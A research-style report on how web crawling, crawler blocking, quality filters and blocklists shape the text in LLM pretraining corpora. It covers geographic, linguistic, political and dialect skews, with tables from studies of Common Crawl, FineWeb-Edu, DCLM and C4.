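The engineer Sebastian Nagel called the crawl a "stratified sample" in reply to a question from Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*, a thread on the project's mailing list. Each registered domain is a stratum, a subgroup that gets its own sample, and the domain's centrality rank sets the size of that sample. Nagel (2022) explained in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* that the rank also limits how many of a site's addresses enter the database before sampling, and that the crawler drops any address it hasn't come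 across for 13 months. In *Mixture of questions*, he told Stegrell (2023) that new addresses come from links on public pages and from sitemaps, which are site owners' published lists of their pages. The crawler is therefore unlikely to find a page that has no incoming links and appears in no sitemap.

Weighting could correct for these unequal samples only if we knew how many pages each domain holds, and for most domains nobody does. The director told Baack that the web is "practically infinite".

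A crawler that followed every address would fill up with spam, so there is good reason to use links to choose what to crawl. Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality to PageRank, Google's better-known measure, because spammers find it harder to manipulate. The director also expected that a crawl ten times larger would mostly add junk. But harmonic centrality can give similar scores to a spam site and the website of a small, isolated community, since few well-connected sites link to either.

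About half of the addresses in each monthly crawl have appeared in earlier ones, partly because top domains such as Wikipedia always score highly. Such overlaps can help estimate how much of the web a crawl misses. In *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) estimated this for a separate archive of German university websites, using 15 crawls from 2013 to 2021. If two crawls picked pages at random at the same moment, the share of the first crawl's pages that also appeared in the second would equal the share of all reachable pages that a crawl captures. Because real crawls are months apart and some pages disappear in between, the researchers measured how the overlap shrank as the gap grew and extended the trend back to a gap of zero.

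Each crawl captured an estimated 46 percent of the reachable pages. This estimate is probably too high if the crawler kept returning to the same well-linked pages, because that would increase the overlap without increasing coverage. German universities are also well-connected institutions in a rich country, so coverage of less prominent parts of the web could be much lower.

### Languages and regions with few links

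English was the language of 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Common Crawl's setup further favors English because its servers are in the United States and multilingual sites tend to send their English version by default. In one release, Common Crawl also restored a header requesting English content from every site. Ortiz Suarez (2024), in *Expanding the Language and Cultural Coverage of Common Crawl*, acknowledged that the organization's data "has always been biased towards English content".

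Most of the imbalance, however, seems to come from the web itself. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, compared a billion tokens from a recent crawl with the million websites that Chrome users visit most. The mix of languages was similar, apart from some extra German. About half of the popular sites were in English, roughly double the estimated share of internet users who speak it. The comparison can't show how well the crawl covers minor languages, because most of their sites are too small to be in the top million.

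Common Crawl also publishes the share of its pages under each continent's country domains, such as .de for Germany or .ke for Kenya.

| Domain ending | 2016 (% of pages) | 2026 (% of pages) |
|---|---|---|
| European countries | 12.77 | 29.70 |
| Asian countries | 2.48 | 8.89 |
| South American countries | 0.81 | 2.97 |
| North American countries | 0.95 | 1.59 |
| Oceanian countries | 1.09 | 1.48 |
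| African countries | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| .com and .net | 68.20 | 44.95 |

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, but Germany's country domain alone supplied seven times as many pages in 2026 as all African country domains combined. Still, the African share has more than doubled since 2016, and the Asian share has more than tripled. The archive is therefore no narrower geographically under the link-based method than it was when it relied on lists of addresses that other companies donated.

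The table also misses much of what people outside Europe publish. Researchers in Qatar gave Common Crawl a list of 30,000 Arabic domains, of which only about 15 percent had a country ending. Most of the rest used endings such as .com. A first quality check removed domains that Arabic-speaking annotators rated as low quality or that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rejected. All the domains came from past crawls, yet Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) reports that only 46 percent of the 19,001 that passed the check turned up in the three latest crawls.

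Some widely spoken languages have hardly any text in Common Crawl. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, copies the shares of individual languages from Common Crawl's statistics for August 2026. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, accounted for 0.0127 percent of pages, or about 270,000. Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia, accounted for 0.0046 percent, or about 100,000. An automatic language detector produced these counts, so their accuracy depends on the detector's.

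Language detectors often perform poorly on these languages. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label web text in 109 languages and tested eight detectors on it. They found that existing tests overstate detectors' accuracy on web pages for many languages. Part of the problem is that detectors often learn rare languages from Bible translations, since little other text is available. One such detector, GlotLID, tends to select religious text when it sorts web pages. A developer who uses a detector like this to collect text in a small language may get a lot of scripture and miss much of what its speakers write to each other.

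Common Crawl now invites people to suggest sites in their languages as starting points for its crawler. By September 2025, 67 people had added over 4,700 addresses, according to Vaughan, a Common Crawl engineer. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but 4,700 is very few compared with the billions of addresses in the database.

### Which sites refuse AI crawlers

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to specify which crawlers may visit and which pages they may read, but compliance is voluntary. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that GPTBot, its crawler for training data, would follow these files, and many sites soon used them to block it.

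Bouchaud and Ramaciotti downloaded the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites in September 2025. Of these sites, 10.6 percent disallowed GPTBot and 9.5 percent disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, but only 4.0 percent disallowed Google's search crawler. Popular sites were more restrictive, and a quarter of the top thousand disallowed GPTBot. More than 14 percent of news and entertainment sites also disallowed it, compared with 9 percent of educational sites and 4 percent of shops.

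The differences among news outlets were much larger. The researchers combined the robots.txt files of 3,668 outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets on political leaning and factual accuracy. Of the outlets rated neutral, 58.0 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4 percent blocked it, compared with 8.4 percent of those rated mixed and 3.7 percent of those rated low.

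These may be largely the same pattern counted twice. If most neutral outlets also have high factual ratings, the figures can't show whether blocking is associated with neutrality or with factual rating, or whether both reflect a third factor such as size or business model. A newspaper that sells subscriptions has an obvious reason to refuse free copying, whereas a campaigning site may want its message to spread widely. The ratings are also one organization's judgments.

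A second measure of politics also shows that sites near the center block GPTBot more often than sites at the edges, but it doesn't show the large gap between left and right that the first did. An earlier study had matched Twitter accounts to US voter registrations and scored domains from −1, if only Democrats shared their links, to +1, if only Republicans did. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 15,200 of these domains. Of those with scores between −0.5 and 0.5, 18.5 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3 percent of those further left and 7.0 percent of those further right. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, sites with balanced and partisan audiences had blocked Common Crawl at nearly the same low rates, 2.6 and 3.0 percent, so the later difference between them seems to be a reaction to AI training.

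### How blocking changes a corpus

If every outlet published the same amount and every block removed all of an outlet's text, a new crawl by GPTBot would keep 42 percent of the text from neutral outlets and 96 percent from right-leaning ones. Neutral news would then be kept at 0.44 times the rate of right-leaning news. Actual corpora have changed less than this.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's text from 2020 with its text from 2025. The share of tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent, while the share from hyperpartisan outlets rose from 19.3 to 24.8 percent on the right and from 18.9 to 22.4 percent on the left. They do not state what total these percentages are based on, and it is almost certainly not the same for all of them. If every figure were a share of the whole corpus, hyperpartisan outlets would account for 47 percent of FineWeb's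 2025 text, which is very hard to believe because the corpus also includes so many shops, hobby sites and company pages. More likely, the partisan figures are shares of the text from rated outlets only, while the figures for factual reporting are shares of all text.

On that reading, the partisan shares could rise without any additional partisan text, because other outlets had withdrawn. Withdrawal by neutral outlets alone would have raised left and right in the same proportion, but the right's share grew by about 29 percent and the left's by about 19. The difference might be due to the higher rate of blocking among left-leaning outlets, or to changes in how much each outlet published or how Common Crawl sampled it. The researchers explicitly draw no causal conclusion. Their other comparison, based on who shared the links, shows a smaller change, with hyperpartisan domains of both kinds going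 from 27.7 to 31.0 percent of tokens, again without a stated base. The paper's discussion mentions much larger increases since 2023, of 54.6 percent for the left and 43.5 percent for the right, but doesn't give the underlying shares.

A shift of this kind would affect which words appear together, and those patterns are much of what a language model learns. In FineWeb, "transgender" appeared notably often with "children" and "school" in sentences from hyperpartisan right-wing sites, and with "people" and "rights" in sentences from their left-wing counterparts.

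By August 2025, the domains that supplied over 20 percent of FineWeb-Edu's pre-2024 text had barred Common Crawl from those same pages. Quality scores would not show a developer this loss, because the share of FineWeb that scored high enough for the educational subset rose from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterwards. Common Crawl's documentation cites a 2025 conference paper in which models trained on data that respected opt-outs lost almost no general knowledge, but a test of general knowledge reveals little about the balance of viewpoints.

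A site that blocks crawlers in robots.txt may still be in training data, because older snapshots contain pages from before the block and developers commonly combine many years of snapshots. Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* reports just three records from bbc.com in the July 2026 crawl, but OpenWebText still contains 116,000 documents from bbc.co.uk. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* covers a November 2025 dispute in which *The Atlantic* questioned how Common Crawl handled publishers' deletion requests and the organization denied having misled them. An article may also enter training data through copies on other sites, or when users paste it into a chatbot whose developer trains on conversations.

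Robots.txt files can also understate the restrictions on web data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an audit of C4 in which robots.txt restricted about 5 percent of the corpus, while websites' terms of service restricted 45 percent. Large social networks such as Facebook blocked Common Crawl long before the dispute over AI, so the crawl lacks a great deal of informal writing by people who have no website of their own.

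Licensing agreements can give some AI companies access to news that is blocked to others. In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* all admitted OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to such agreements. Two companies with identical filters could therefore train on quite different news. Licensing probably also favors big publishers, because a contract with one takes about as much effort to negotiate as a contract with a local paper but brings in more text. All six are prominent papers from the United States, Britain, Germany and France, much like the outlets that already dominated OpenWebText. A robots.txt file shows only which crawlers may enter a site, so outsiders can't tell how much of this journalism OpenAI uses for pretraining.

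## Tests of quality filters on text by known authors

To find out whose text quality filters remove, researchers need to know something about who wrote it, but most web pages contain little information about their authors. One research team therefore used student newspapers, which come from schools with known addresses, and another used the "about" pages where site owners describe themselves.

### Student newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

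Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high schools published online between 2010 and 2019. They used each school's address to find official figures on home values, education and voting in the surrounding area, but had no data on individual students. All the schools used the same website template and had at least 100 articles online, so the collection probably misses the poorest schools and some of the richest, which may build their own sites.

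OpenAI never released GPT-3's filter, so the team rebuilt it from the published description. They trained a classifier on counts of words and word pairs to distinguish Wikipedia, Books3 and OpenWebText from ordinary Common Crawl pages. Its accuracy on held-out text was about 92 percent. They scored every article from 0 to 1, averaged the scores for each school, and fitted a linear regression to the 968 schools with usable data.

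| Difference between schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −0.069 |
| All local adults have a bachelor's degree instead of none | +0.059 |
| Public instead of private | +0.015 |
| Median home value twice as high | +0.010 |
| Twice as many students | +0.006 |

Each of these differences is statistically significant and most are small, but they add up. The regression predicts an average score of about 0.25 for a hypothetical public school with 400 students in a county that is 70 percent rural, where 20 percent of local adults have a degree and the median home costs $125,000. It predicts about 0.35 for a school with 1,600 students in an entirely urban county, where 50 percent of local adults have a degree and the median home costs $500,000. Both schools are public and have 15 students per teacher.

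These features account for 14 percent of the variation between schools (R² = 0.14), so a school's circumstances are a weak predictor of its newspaper's score. The skew still matters in a corpus, because the unexplained differences largely cancel out when many schools are combined. An R² of 0.14 corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 between predicted and actual school averages. The correlation for single articles must be much lower, since articles from the same school also vary, but by Meng's identity even a correlation of 0.05 between selection and an opinion can shift that opinion's share by several percentage points.

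It is less clear which of the features matters, because they are so closely correlated that the data can't really be used to separate their effects. When the team added the racial makeup of each school, home values no longer had a significant effect, and neither did the share of Black or Hispanic students. When they instead added the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote, it had a strong negative association with scores, and home values and rural share were no longer significant. Gururangan and colleagues considered wealth and geography a more plausible influence on students' writing than their parents' politics, and left the vote out of their main model. Whatever the cause, the filter gave lower scores to student writing from Republican areas.

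The same filter's scores agreed poorly with three other standards of quality. They did not differ significantly between 9,900 articles from news outlets with high ratings for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings. On 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The filter scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below prize-winning fiction and nonfiction, and below amateur fan fiction. These comparisons show that the filter measures something different from the other standards, but not that those standards are right, since Pulitzer juries and examiners have biases of their own.

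The essay question and the examiners' marks together explained 71 percent of the variation in the filter's scores for the essays, and nearly all of that came from the question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 0.67 higher than those on the exam's reference question, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a group scored 0.02 lower. The travel essays often drew on personal experience. In 10,000 opinion pieces from the school newspapers, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 0.05, doubling the length raised it by 0.09, and writing entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election instead of food raised it by 0.35.

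### From a gap in scores to a gap in retention

How much a difference of 0.10 matters depends on how developers turn scores into decisions. For a document with score *s*, GPT-3's sampling rule is

probability of keeping the document = (2 − *s*)⁻⁹.

The formula holds because the software function in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* uses a Pareto distribution shifted to start at 0. An ordinary Pareto distribution starts at 1, so the rule would have kept every document. Figures in *The Pile* also fit the shifted version. With an exponent of 1 instead of 9, the formula gives even a document with a score of 0 a 50 percent chance of being kept. *The Pile* used that setting, and the rule kept 59 percent of its crawl data.

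For the two scores in the example,

(2 − 0.25)⁻⁹ ≈ 0.0065 and (2 − 0.35)⁻⁹ ≈ 0.0110.

OpenAI's rule would keep 0.65 percent of documents that score 0.25 and 1.10 percent of those that score 0.35, so a document that scores 0.35 would be about 1.7 times as likely to be kept.

That ratio applies to documents with exactly these scores, and two schools with these average scores could have a different ratio. Retention rises so steeply near a score of 1 that a few articles scoring close to 1 can make up most of what the rule keeps. In the extreme case where every article scores either 0 or 1, 25 percent of the first school's articles and 35 percent of the second's score 1, so the relative retention is 1.4. OpenAI's original classifier may also have produced somewhat different scores from the rebuilt one.

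Student articles score well compared with most web pages. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, ran the same rebuilt filter on a large sample of ordinary pages, and 90 percent scored below 0.193. An article with the rural school's average score would rank in the top tenth. OpenAI's rule deliberately keeps some documents unlike the reference corpus, so no page in the lower 90 percent is more than 2.5 times as likely to survive as any other page in that group. A cutoff that admits only the top tenth would remove the whole group.

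### What site owners say about themselves

Lucy and colleagues searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for sites with an "about" page and found 10.3 million. They used each site's "about" page to learn about its owner and tested the filters on another page chosen at random from the same site. Programs grouped the sites into 50 topics, separated individuals from organizations, picked out statements such as "I am a designer", and matched place names to countries. The country label was right for about 91 percent of the sites in a manual check. The researchers avoided race and gender, which people state less often and programs can easily get wrong.

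The researchers tested ten filters. Four were reference classifiers that differed only in their positive examples. The others were the Wikipedia perplexity filter from Wenzek and colleagues, a set of rules that DeepMind wrote for its model Gopher, and four language detectors. For each filter that gives scores, the researchers looked at which sites' pages scored in the top tenth and the bottom tenth. If a filter treated all groups alike, 10 percent of every group would be in the top tenth and 10 percent in the bottom tenth.

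| Standard of quality | Highest share in the top tenth | Highest share in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt GPT-3 mix | News sites 27%, correspondents 38% | Home-related sites 21%, home inspectors 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News sites 32%, game developers 43% | Real estate sites 20%, home inspectors 31% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News sites 28%, correspondents 32% | Personal blogs 21%, quilters 25% |
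| Wikipedia | Research sites 26%, laureates 35% | Cleaning and repair sites 22%, wedding planners 21% |
| Low perplexity under a Wikipedia model | Law sites 24%, law clerks 30% | Fashion sites 24%, jewelry designers 17% |

The reference corpus clearly shapes the results. Reddit's users seem to link to many pages about software, and the classifier trained on those links favored game developers, data scientists and software engineers. The Wikipedia classifier favored sopranos, conductors and composers. It put about a fifth of the pages by people who call themselves "momma", "mama" or "mommy" in the bottom tenth. Even the two filters trained on Wikipedia had only a weak rank correlation (0.38) across topics.

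All five quality models tended to give higher scores to pages by people in more prestigious occupations. The relationship was small but statistically significant. Vocabulary widened the differences between occupations. Pages from occupations that a filter already favored usually scored even higher when they used many words typical of the occupation, while pages from the lowest-scoring occupations scored no higher, or scored lower, when they did so.

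Individuals did better than organizations on every filter, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organizations can pay for editing. Individuals' share of sites rose from 25 percent to 37 percent in the top tenth under the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, and the Gopher rules removed 25.9 percent of their pages, compared with 28.3 percent for organizations. This was partly because organizations own most of the shops and product catalogs, which score badly. But individuals also did better within most topics on nine of the ten filters. Organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and more of their "words" contained no letters.

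So these filters don't simply favor institutions over private people. But people who run a website with a page about themselves aren't typical of the public. The occupations in the data are mostly creative and media-related, and people who only comment on other people's sites are missing.

### Regions and language detectors

Pages from Asia scored low on several of the filters. The largest difference that Lucy and colleagues highlight came from CLD2, a language detector that the developers of *The Pile* used. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe.

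The effect on a corpus is smaller than that ratio suggests, because CLD2 removed only about 5 percent of all pages in the test. If it removed 5 percent of Northern European pages and, at that ratio, 12 percent of East Asian ones, it would keep 95 and 88 percent, a relative retention of 0.93. However, the test probably understates how much language detection removes overall. The team had to drop pages with a fastText English score of 0.5 or less before they began, and those pages are the most likely to mix languages. Among the remaining pages, the bottom tenth had fastText scores below 0.68. FineWeb and the corpus in *Olmo 3* both require 0.65, so their pipelines probably remove many of the same pages.

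Some of the East Asian gap comes from topic, since 29 percent of that region's sites belonged to a cluster about industrial equipment that scored poorly everywhere. But the gap remained when the researchers controlled for topic and length. Regions with low English scores had more paragraphs that the detectors labeled as another language. Some of these really were in Chinese, Spanish or Polish, because the writer switched languages or the page included a translation. Others were in English but full of product names, personal names and places outside the English-speaking world. Either kind of paragraph could cause a filter to remove a page by an English speaker, such as an engineer in Taiwan.

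Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's filter scores and its gross domestic product, although earlier research had suggested that some language technology works better for richer countries. East Asia includes several rich economies whose pages scored low, and people in poorer countries who publish a website in English may be unusually well educated. The result need not conflict with the finding about American home values, because a national average can't show whether filters favor better-off people within a country.

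### What newer filters select

All ten filters in the *AboutMe* test predate the methods behind FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) appear to have run the most recent test on the same data, in *QuRating*. They had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four questions: which text is better written, contains more facts and trivia, has more educational value, or requires more expertise. They then trained a smaller model on these judgments to rate texts, and used its ratings to select 10 percent of the *AboutMe* pages.

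| Criterion | Kept most often | Kept least often |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Art therapists 17% | "MVPs" 7% |
| Facts and trivia | Postdoctoral fellows 19% | Manicurists 6% |
| Educational value | Pathologists 18% | Bands 6% |
| Required expertise | Postdoctoral fellows 22% | "Mommies" 6% |

The share of pages kept ranged only from 8 to 13 percent across regions. Selection by writing style kept 12 percent of pages from Western Europe and 8 percent from Eastern Asia. Selection by educational value also kept 8 percent from Eastern Asia, but it kept 10 percent from sub-Saharan Africa, which was about average.

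Wettig and colleagues describe their rates as slightly more balanced than those of the filters that Lucy and colleagues tested. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the earlier test used fixed cutoffs, whereas Wettig and colleagues sampled pages at random, giving higher-rated pages a better chance. That chance was proportional to exp(rating/2), with ratings scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so at each draw a page rated one standard deviation above another was only about 1.6 times as likely to be picked. When they instead used a cutoff, as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM do, and kept only the top 10 percent, the differences became far larger in every category.

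Some pages rated high for educational value were merely about schools or universities. A classroom teacher's site could therefore get a high rating even if it taught nothing.

Researchers have analyzed what FineWeb-Edu and DCLM keep by topic and format, but not by known author. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labeled a 200-billion-token corpus with 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorial or comment section. Both filters increased the share of text about politics, health, history, and science and technology. They also favored encyclopedic articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. FineWeb-Edu changed the mix of topics more, while DCLM kept much more entertainment, gaming, creative writing and comment text.

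FineWeb-Edu and DCLM also favor different websites. *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied both filters to the same pool and kept a tenth of it. The *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* were among the 15 largest sources in a random selection, but none of them was among the 15 largest for either filter. FineWeb-Edu more than doubled Wikipedia's share, to 0.85 percent of the text, and favored sites such as Britannica and the US government's library of medical research. DCLM's largest sources were a physics forum, a mathematics forum, Reddit and the technology news and discussion site Slashdot. Three of the five older quality models, including the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, had ranked news sites highest. Compared with those three, the newer filters seem to give less preference to journalists and more to encyclopedia editors, scientists and people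 who answer questions on technical forums.

DCLM's classifier is simple enough that Shum and colleagues could calculate how much each word affects its score. "Why", "Answer:" and "ELI5" (short for "Explain Like I'm Five") were among the words that raised it most, and "Comment", "Posted" and "About" were among those that lowered it most. The family blog from the earlier example would probably contain all three words that lower the score, because blogging software adds them. The two filters also select documents of different lengths, averaging about 2,500 characters under DCLM and 5,100 under FineWeb-Edu, compared with 3,500 in the random selection.

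Developers can offset one filter's preferences by mixing in data selected by the other. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a small open model, found that a mix of 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM combined most of the benchmark strengths of both. Such a mix covers more kinds of writing, but both filters favor science and question-answering text, which resembles exams. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on an English and French model, mixed benchmark questions into a large web corpus and found that the classifiers that produce the most efficient training data also tended to rank those questions highest.

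### Topic or author

If a filter keeps less of one group's text than another's, the groups may write about different things, or the filter may treat them differently when they write about the same thing. Let *p*_A(*t*) be the share of group A's pages that are on topic *t*, and let *r*_A(*t*) be the share of those pages that the filter keeps. Group A's overall retention rate is *R*_A = Σ *p*_A(*t*) *r*_A(*t*), and group B's works the same way. The gap between them splits exactly into two sums:

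*R*_A − *R*_B = Σ (*p*_A(*t*) − *p*_B(*t*)) × *r̄*(*t*) + Σ *p̄*(*t*) × (*r*_A(*t*) − *r*_B(*t*)),

where a bar means the average of the two groups' values. The first sum is the effect of topic. The second is the effect of everything else that distinguishes the authors, such as their style, dialect and page layout.

Suppose group A writes 60 percent of its pages about science and 40 percent about crafts, while group B writes 20 percent about science and 80 percent about crafts. A filter keeps 20 percent of A's science pages and 16 percent of B's, and 5 percent of A's craft pages and 4 percent of B's. Overall, it keeps 14 percent of A's pages and 6.4 percent of B's. Of the 7.6-point gap, 5.4 points come from the groups' different mixes of topics, and 2.2 come from the filter keeping a smaller share of B's pages on the same topic.

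Nobody seems to have published this calculation for a quality filter, but the available evidence suggests that topic is the larger part for the older classifiers. When Lucy and colleagues put topic, region, length and type of owner into one regression, many topics had stronger effects on quality scores than region or type of owner did. The essay results also support this, as does the design of the classifiers, which count words and word pairs and so detect subject matter far better than they detect how well someone argues.

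Differences in topic could explain most of the gap between rural and urban schools, since the regression on schools didn't include topic or length. The results for opinion pieces suggest that a newspaper that switched 30 percent of its articles from food to the presidential election would raise its average score by about 0.10, which equals the whole difference between the two hypothetical schools. Students in cities may well write more about national politics, but Gururangan and colleagues did not test whether this explains the gap.

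Author effects do appear in some results, such as the advantage of individuals over organizations within topics and the low English scores of Asian pages after controlling for topic. The clearest evidence about style comes from *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), which used a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the average scores from two Nemotron-CC classifiers rose from about 1.2 to 1.6. Between 5 and 7 percent of the pages moved from below the usual cutoff of 3 to above it. This is a big change, because FineWeb-Edu keeps less than a tenth of FineWeb's text.

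Rewritten pages scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas studied. The rewriting model may have introduced errors. It may also have made confusing pages clearer, in which case some of the increase reflects real improvement. But the filter was trained on Llama's ratings, which were generous. On 100 pages where rewriting had changed the score most, students who applied FineWeb-Edu's own criteria gave ratings 0.77 points lower than Llama's. People who already write like an encyclopedia get higher scores without a rewrite, and nobody knows how this advantage is distributed across regions or social classes.

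Controlling for topic can also hide part of an author effect. Quilters mostly write about quilting, so a comparison within that topic would show no disadvantage for them even if the filter removed nearly everything they wrote. The corpus loses their text whether the low scores come from the topic or the author, so the distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A developer could offset a topic effect by keeping a fixed share of each topic, but that would not help authors whose pages score low within every topic.

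Most of FineWeb-Edu's benchmark gain seems to come from its mix of topics and formats. *Organize the Web* trained billion-parameter models on pages drawn at random in the same proportions of topic and format that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters had produced. This recovered 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's average improvement but only 35 percent of DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu's choice of pages within each topic and format still changed the training data a lot. The model trained on random pages in FineWeb-Edu's proportions had a perplexity of 12.9 on held-out text, close to the 12.1 for the unfiltered mix, while the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's own selection had a perplexity of 14.7. Any effect of authorship beyond topic and format would come from this choice of pages, which moves the model further from ordinary web text and adds little to its benchmark scores.

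There seems to be no published test of FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or Nemotron-CC on text whose authors' occupations, regions or social circumstances are known. The same is true of the updated classifier in *Olmo 3* and of the filters that closed laboratories use. The nearest substitute is *Data Caricatures* (2025), which tested 16 filters, including FineWeb-Edu's, on dialect. Results for the older filters are a poor guide to the newer ones, which learned from school lessons and chatbot answers instead of news and Reddit links. The cutoff also matters. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that lowering FineWeb-Edu's from 3 to 2 increases the text from 1.3 to 5.4 trillion tokens, and the additional pages could come from quite different people. The *AboutMe* data and the classifiers for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are public, so outsiders could run the missing tests on those two filters.

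## Tests of filters on dialect and on mentions of social groups

Even when a page's author is unknown, its dialect suggests who wrote it, and words such as "lesbian" or "Guatemalan" show whom it is about. A filter that removes newspaper reports on same-sex marriage changes what a model can learn about gay people. If a filter instead removes text that gay people wrote, even on an unrelated subject such as bridge repair, it changes whose words the model learns from.

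Most of the research on dialect concerns African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many African Americans speak. AAL has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" means he drives regularly, and "he at home" leaves out "is". Researchers compare AAL with mainstream American English, the variety that schools and newspapers treat as standard.

### The C4 blocklist

The best-known early test concerned C4's list of "bad words", which was originally used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the list. The list had removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6 percent) but 21 percent of all tokens, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents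 into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Largely sexual clusters accounted for only 31 percent of these documents. Other clusters were about medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

To study dialect, the team used a detector that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets. Those researchers matched the tweets' locations with US census data so that the detector could learn which words are typical of areas with different racial and ethnic makeups. It estimates how well a text fits each of four varieties of English: AAL, Hispanic-aligned, White-aligned and other. The team labeled each document with the highest-scoring variety.

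The blocklist removed 42 percent of the AAL documents and 32 percent of the Hispanic-aligned ones, but only 6.2 percent of the White-aligned ones. AAL documents survived at 0.62 times the rate of White-aligned ones (0.58 / 0.938). This is probably partly because the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The word is less offensive when they use it, but the blocklist removes documents containing it regardless of who is speaking.

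The blocklist also removed text about minorities. The team searched for terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and found that those for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay", the researchers judged 22 percent of those with "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

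Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web text. C4's blocklist has continued to affect training data because later corpora such as Dolma include C4.

### How much AAL is in 12 corpora

*Data Caricatures* ran the same detector on 12 open corpora, using a sample of each of the four largest. The table gives the results for eight of the corpora and for C4 without its blocklist.

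| Corpus | Documents labeled AAL (%) |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web corpus | 0.18 |
| Dolma | 0.12 |
| RefinedWeb, another web corpus | 0.12 |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11 |
| C4 | 0.07 |
| FineWeb | 0.03 |
| DCLM | 0.01 |
| OpenWebText | 0.01 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009 |

The paper's document counts for RedPajama-v2 imply a share of 0.39 percent, higher than the percentage it reports, but its counts for FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu match the reported percentages. Because 17 percent of the AAL documents appear in more than one corpus, combining corpora yields less AAL than the sum of their separate counts.

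C4's blocklist reduced the number of AAL documents by 37 percent, from 447,032 to 280,604, which is close to the earlier result. But even without the blocklist, AAL made up only 0.11 percent of documents, so most of its scarcity has other causes. By the paper's estimate, about 10 percent of Americans speak AAL. Even an unfiltered web corpus would not reach that figure, because servers outside the United States host about half of C4's pages and many AAL speakers probably switch to mainstream English when they write for a website.

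AAL is far scarcer in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, from which a classifier selected it. Its share of FineWeb-Edu divided by its share of FineWeb gives its relative retention compared with all documents:

0.00088 / 0.0276 ≈ 0.032.

The educational filter kept AAL documents at roughly one thirtieth of the average rate. By the same calculation, C4's much-criticized blocklist kept them at about two-thirds of the average rate.

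This estimate is rough. The FineWeb figure comes from 10,470 AAL documents in a sample of 38 million, and sampling error alone could put the result anywhere from about 1/26 to 1/37. The calculation also assumes that both counts cover the same web snapshots. It doesn't isolate the effect of dialect, because a filter for educational text removes most song lyrics and casual chat in any dialect, and AAL is probably more common in those than in textbooks.

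### Errors of the dialect detector

A more basic problem is that many of the documents labeled AAL aren't in AAL. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics judged whether each of 1,054 texts from C4 and its version without the blocklist had recognizable AAL features. All the texts had detector scores of at least 0.5 for AAL.

| Detector score for AAL | Documents in C4 | Texts with AAL features, according to annotators (%) |
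|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9 |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0 |

When each row is weighted by its number of documents, the annotators confirmed about 42 percent of the detector's results. They agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the low rate is probably due to detector errors.

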